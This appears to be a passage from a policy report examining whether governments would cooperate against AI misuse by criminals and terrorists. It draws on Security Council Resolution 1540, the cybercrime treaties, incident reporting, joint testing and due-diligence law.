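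Security disputes are less encouraging. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 China rejected an arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, after refusing to take part in the case. A dispute over an AI finding that threatened a military advantage would probably resemble these cases more than the steel dispute.

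A useful early sign that the United States or China would comply with an international AI body would be if its government let an international team publish a bad test result for one of the country's leading models, then delayed the model's release until a second test confirmed a fix. It would be stronger evidence if a government stopped a training run after a finding it had voted against and let inspectors check that the run had not restarted. A single case involving a commercial model would be weak evidence of how a government would treat military projects. Observers would need to see the same behaviour when compliance meant falling behind a rival.

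## Whether states will cooperate against misuse by criminals and terrorists

The United States and China may refuse to limit their own military AI, but neither wants a terrorist group to use AI to design a pathogen. Many people therefore expect governments to consent more readily to rules against misuse, meaning people or groups deliberately using AI to cause harm. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks with China would focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. Even some supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China, and sceptics thought the talks could backfire.

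A government's gain from cheating, G in the compliance condition, should be small if the rule restrains only criminals and terrorists. But policing them costs money, and some governments benefit from criminals who attack their rivals.

### Resolution 1540

The strongest precedent is a rule that the Security Council imposed on every state at once. By early 2004, investigators had exposed a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The NPT binds governments and has little to say about private smugglers. That April the Council filled the gap with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires all states to:

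- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- adopt and enforce laws against such attempts, including helping or financing them
- secure dangerous materials and control their export, transport and financing

The Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, which allowed it to act under Chapter VII and impose binding rules on all states, as Chatham House explained at the time. Pakistan, then one of the Council's fifteen members, objected to the Council making law for the whole world but still voted in favour. The rules were easier to accept because each state would write and enforce its own laws, with no foreign inspectors.

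Resolution 1540 asked states for a first report within six months. By 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one, and eight had sent nothing in 21 years. States had submitted 539 reports, an average of fewer than two updates per reporting state. Only two states sent additional information during the period covered by the 1540 Committee, which consists of all the Security Council's members.

A report is also weak evidence that a state has done what the resolution requires. The committee's experts record each state's measures in a table, where an "X" means only that they found a relevant measure. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains that these tables do not measure compliance and that the committee publishes them with the state's consent. The Council, however, imposed the obligations themselves without asking each state.

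Progress has been slow on some of the duties. UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, puts the figure for controls on financing the export of weapons-related goods at 58 percent and finds no significant improvement since 2016. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any committee member can block the experts' proposals. The United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings, while Russia wanted the committee to direct them strictly.

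Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw attempts by terrorists to make biological weapons, with or without AI. It might also cover some AI models, because the "related materials" that states must control include technology on their national control lists. A government could arguably add a model that is unusually helpful to weapon makers to its list. But the resolution does not require governments to test models for this ability, and it does not cover ordinary cyberattacks.

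The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI misuse. That would take nine votes and no veto, so the United States and China would both have to accept it, but 193 states would not have to sign a treaty. The United States rejects "centralized control" of AI by international bodies, and a resolution that left enforcement to governments would be easier to reconcile with that position. Experience with Resolution 1540 suggests that such a resolution would quickly produce reports and new laws, but that nobody would know how well those laws worked.

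### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments find it harder to agree about cybercrime, partly because they disagree about what should be a crime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It had 82 parties by July 2026, including the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped prepare the convention but never signed it, and later argued that a clause on access to data in other countries threatened its sovereignty. EU Cyber Direct notes that India shared that concern and also objected that it had no part in drafting the text.

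Russia pressed for a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). India, Norway and the Netherlands signed in September 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database Overheid.nl. The United States has not signed. China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have, although UN monitors and Western governments have accused all four of carrying out cyberattacks.

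The three ratifying states, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, all opted out of the clause that lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes, according to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar also rejected the articles on online child sexual abuse material, grooming and sharing intimate images without consent, saying that they contradicted Islamic law and its own legislation. Qatar presumably opposes child abuse, but a government can condemn a crime and still object to the way a treaty defines it.

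Negotiations on a supplementary protocol could make these disagreements worse. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, while Russia's draft covers extremism, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. The United Kingdom first wants proof that the convention and other agreements do not already cover the conduct. According to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, the United States questioned whether this was the right time to negotiate.

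Anjum and Abdalla point out that the cybercrime convention's wording does not depend on the technology used, so it can already cover hacking with AI. A broad new offence of "AI misuse" could help governments prosecute their critics. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in February 2026 that Russia wanted similar agreements on AI, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*. Other governments have good reason to read how any such agreement defines its offences closely before accepting it.

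### Criminals who spare their hosts

Some governments also tolerate cybercriminals who attack only foreigners. Alexander Seger, who worked on the Budapest Convention for many years, wrote in Just Security in October 2025 that criminal groups can operate fairly freely in Russia as long as their targets are abroad. Seger is not neutral about a treaty that competes with the Budapest Convention, but Western police have made similar accusations for years.

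A simple model shows why such a government might act against terrorists but not against hackers. Let H be the harm a group would do worldwide and x the share that falls on the country hosting it. Policing the group costs the host C, leaving it alone brings the host a benefit K, and other states offer a reward R for stopping it. The host gains by acting if

x × H + R > C + K

The invented values below all use 100 for H.

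| Group | x | x × H | C + K | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with a contagious pathogen | 0.2 | 20 | 10 + 0 | None |
| Hackers who spare local targets | 0.01 | 1 | 10 + 5 | More than 14 |
| The same hackers attacking locals too | 0.2 | 20 | 10 + 5 | None |

Even a government with many enemies has reason to stop terrorists from releasing a contagious disease, because it could spread to the government's own people. The government may have less reason to stop hackers, who can choose foreign victims and make themselves useful to the state that hosts them. A state's willingness to cooperate against biological terrorism is therefore poor evidence that it will cooperate against cybercrime.

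### Red lines and open-weight models

One proposal is for states to agree on red lines, a few uses of AI that every government must outlaw and every developer must try to prevent. Helping someone make a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. The United States and China alone could cover most frontier developers, and a Security Council resolution could extend the rule to everyone. Both governments would have strong reason to accept a narrow rule, because a pathogen could kill their own people.

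A red line also has to cover the models that criminals can get. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The Daily Signal reported in May that the model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities and that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

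Restricting such a model gives defenders a head start of those seven months plus the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. After that, attackers can download a comparable model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see them. An effective red line would therefore have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of danger.

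That would be a much bigger concession for China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. A narrower agenda may be easier to agree on, but it would not address one of the easiest ways for a criminal group to obtain a capable model.

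### Warnings between rivals

Rival governments sometimes warn each other about terrorists. In December 2017 President Vladimir Putin thanked President Trump for CIA information that Russia said had helped prevent an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

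A government can share a warning without a treaty or another government's consent. It may do so to save lives, to receive warnings in return or to stop a group that threatens it too. The 2024 case shows that this can fail, because the receiving government may not believe a warning from a rival.

Warning a rival about a cyberattack can require a greater sacrifice, because a government that reveals a software flaw gives up the chance to exploit it for spying. But keeping the flaw secret is risky too. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to hit computers around the world, including in Russia and China. If AI helps many groups find the same flaws, keeping one secret will be useful for less time, which should make governments more willing to share it.

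Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the United States and China also advanced work on military crisis communications at the summit where they agreed on their AI incident channel. No warning is publicly known to have been sent through the AI channel.

Bessent described alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to EconoTimes. But if criminals attack American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model, American investigators may know about it before the developer does. The alerts should therefore also cover the other country's models.

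### Reporting incidents and near misses

Governments could require companies to report both incidents and near misses, which are attacks or accidents that safeguards stopped. They could then send each other summaries that leave out details that would help an attacker. Governments would learn about new methods of attack before those methods reached their own countries.

Companies may hide incidents to avoid lawsuits, and governments may hide them to avoid embarrassment. Keeping reports confidential and not punishing incidents automatically would help, although this should not protect reckless companies. Governments also have to agree on what to report. They could start with three events: the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model giving a non-state group useful help with a banned weapon, and an AI-assisted attack that disrupts hospitals, power or water.

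*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argues in its title for regular contact between the two governments. Near misses are a good subject for these talks because they are less embarrassing than disasters. A monthly exchange of minor cases would at least show each government whether the other responds.

### Joint testing for biological and cyber risks

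Two governments could also compare how they test models for biological and cyber risks, provided that they and the developers that own the models agree. Each government would get a second opinion on its methods, and the two might reach a shared view of how dangerous the technology is.

Some evidence suggests that states could cooperate against misuse by criminals and terrorists. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Unofficial groups have also done preparatory work. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened experts since 2019, and Brookings published a report in 2026 on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes.

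The first official talks were less successful. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, and they want both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials.

A realistic biological test may contain information that a terrorist could use, and a realistic cyber test may reveal how a government attacks its rivals. States could avoid this by agreeing on harmless substitute tasks. For example, two states could each test whether their models help beginners grow a harmless microbe, and then compare scores and methods. The results would be less certain than those of a test with a real pathogen, but neither state would have to give the other a weapon recipe or access to its models.

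### Legal assistance and help for poorer states

After an attack, police often need evidence from another country, such as the name of a customer who rented a server. The country holding the evidence must agree to provide it, and usually does because its own police will need similar help later. Vietnam makes reciprocity explicit for extradition by treating the UN convention as a basis for it only with states that do the same.

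The Council of Europe admits that very few reported cybercrimes lead to court decisions. Requests for evidence between governments can take months, and by then the company holding it may have deleted its logs. A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention would let police ask foreign service providers directly for subscriber information and get faster help in emergencies. By July 2026, 52 states had signed it, but only three of the five needed for it to enter into force had ratified it. Most of the signers are friendly to one another, so distrust cannot fully explain the delay.

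Legal assistance can also help a repressive government pursue its critics, so a state should be able to refuse a request when the alleged crime is political speech. However, a government protecting hackers could abuse this exception, so a state that refuses should give reasons that an independent body could review.

A poorer state may want to help but have too few investigators. Aid requires only a donor and a recipient to agree, and the donor benefits because criminals have fewer places to work from. Anjum and Abdalla note that a 2026 INTERPOL operation in Africa led to 1,462 arrests and the recovery of more than $105 million. African governments had good reason to cooperate because online crime had harmed their own citizens.

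Resolution 1540 shows how slowly such help can arrive. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that officials in Costa Rica were still drafting a national plan 22 years after the resolution. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control laws. The UN trained national contacts in Latin America in December 2025 for the first time since 2016. A similar programme for AI would need steady funding for investigators and laboratories as well as workshops.

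### Due diligence and traceable AI

A state can break international law without committing or ordering an attack. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers call the resulting duty to take reasonable steps to prevent such use "due diligence". UN members endorsed a similar voluntary norm for cyberspace in 2015. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as a binding duty, but the United Kingdom has doubted that it is.

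A government's duty to act against AI misuse could begin when it receives a credible warning. It would then have to preserve the evidence, investigate, and stop companies on its territory from serving the attacker. A state might accept this because it could demand the same help from others. Requiring reasonable steps would allow for poor countries' limited means, but it would also let unwilling governments do very little.

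Ignorance would be a weaker excuse if AI systems could be traced to a responsible party. Chesterman wants states to prevent anyone from deploying untraceable AI. This is fairly practical when a company runs the model itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The company could study the activity and close the accounts because the attackers were using its service.

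An open-weight model leaves no such record with its developer. Investigators may be able to identify who published the model, but not who is using it, and a user can remove a digital signature from the code. Data centres are a better place to collect evidence, since a large attack may need rented chips. Governments could require companies that rent out chips to verify their customers and keep logs for, say, a year. The rule would still miss attackers who use their own computers or rent from a country without it.

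### States that tolerate or sponsor misuse

Proving that a government sponsored an attack is harder than proving that it tolerated one. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for a private group's acts only if the state had "effective control" over the operation. An intelligence service that protects hackers and occasionally suggests a target may stay below that threshold. To establish a breach of due diligence, the victim needs to show only that the government knew and failed to take reasonable steps.

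Resolution 1540 also has a gap because it defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A government could claim that a laboratory or hacking group works for the state, and the dispute would then fall under the ordinary treaties on state weapons programmes instead of the resolution.

Russia has shown that a government can act against its hackers when it chooses. In January 2022 its security service arrested 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil and said the United States had requested the arrests. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States on cybercrime largely ended. In terms of the model, Russia now had much less to gain from helping and more use for hackers who attacked the West.

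The UN convention might eventually let a victim sue a sponsoring state. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that Russia may have opened a route to the International Court of Justice by accepting a clause on disputes, but warns that using it would not be simple. Russia could close that route when it ratifies, as the first three ratifying states did.

Governments can do a good deal against a criminal group without the consent of the state that hosts it. In February 2024 police from ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a ransomware group, and the United States later charged its alleged Russian leader. He remained free in Russia, and the group returned in a weaker form. Police can make such groups poorer and confine their members to a few countries, but they cannot arrest people whom a powerful state protects.

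### What would settle the question

Signatures on a treaty against AI misuse would be weak evidence that states will cooperate, since North Korea has signed the cybercrime convention. A better test would be whether a government responds the same way when the victims are its rivals as when they are its friends.

Suppose that, over three years, investigators trace 40 serious AI-assisted attacks to one country, 20 aimed at its friends and 20 at its rivals, and independent experts confirm that the evidence is equally good in both groups. If the host government stopped the attackers in 12 of the cases involving friends and 10 of those involving rivals, the claim that governments share an interest in stopping criminals would look sound. If it stopped them in 12 cases involving friends but only one involving rivals, it would be able to act but doing so selectively. If it stopped them in two cases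 involving friends and one involving rivals, the country might just need more investigators.

Researchers should count biological and cyber cases separately. Several years of prompt warnings about attempted biological attacks, followed by arrests, would support a narrow treaty on biological attacks even if ransomware gangs still had safe havens. If a government ignored a well-documented warning that a group on its territory was using AI to make a contagious pathogen, the claim that states will cooperate against misuse would fail in what should be its strongest case.
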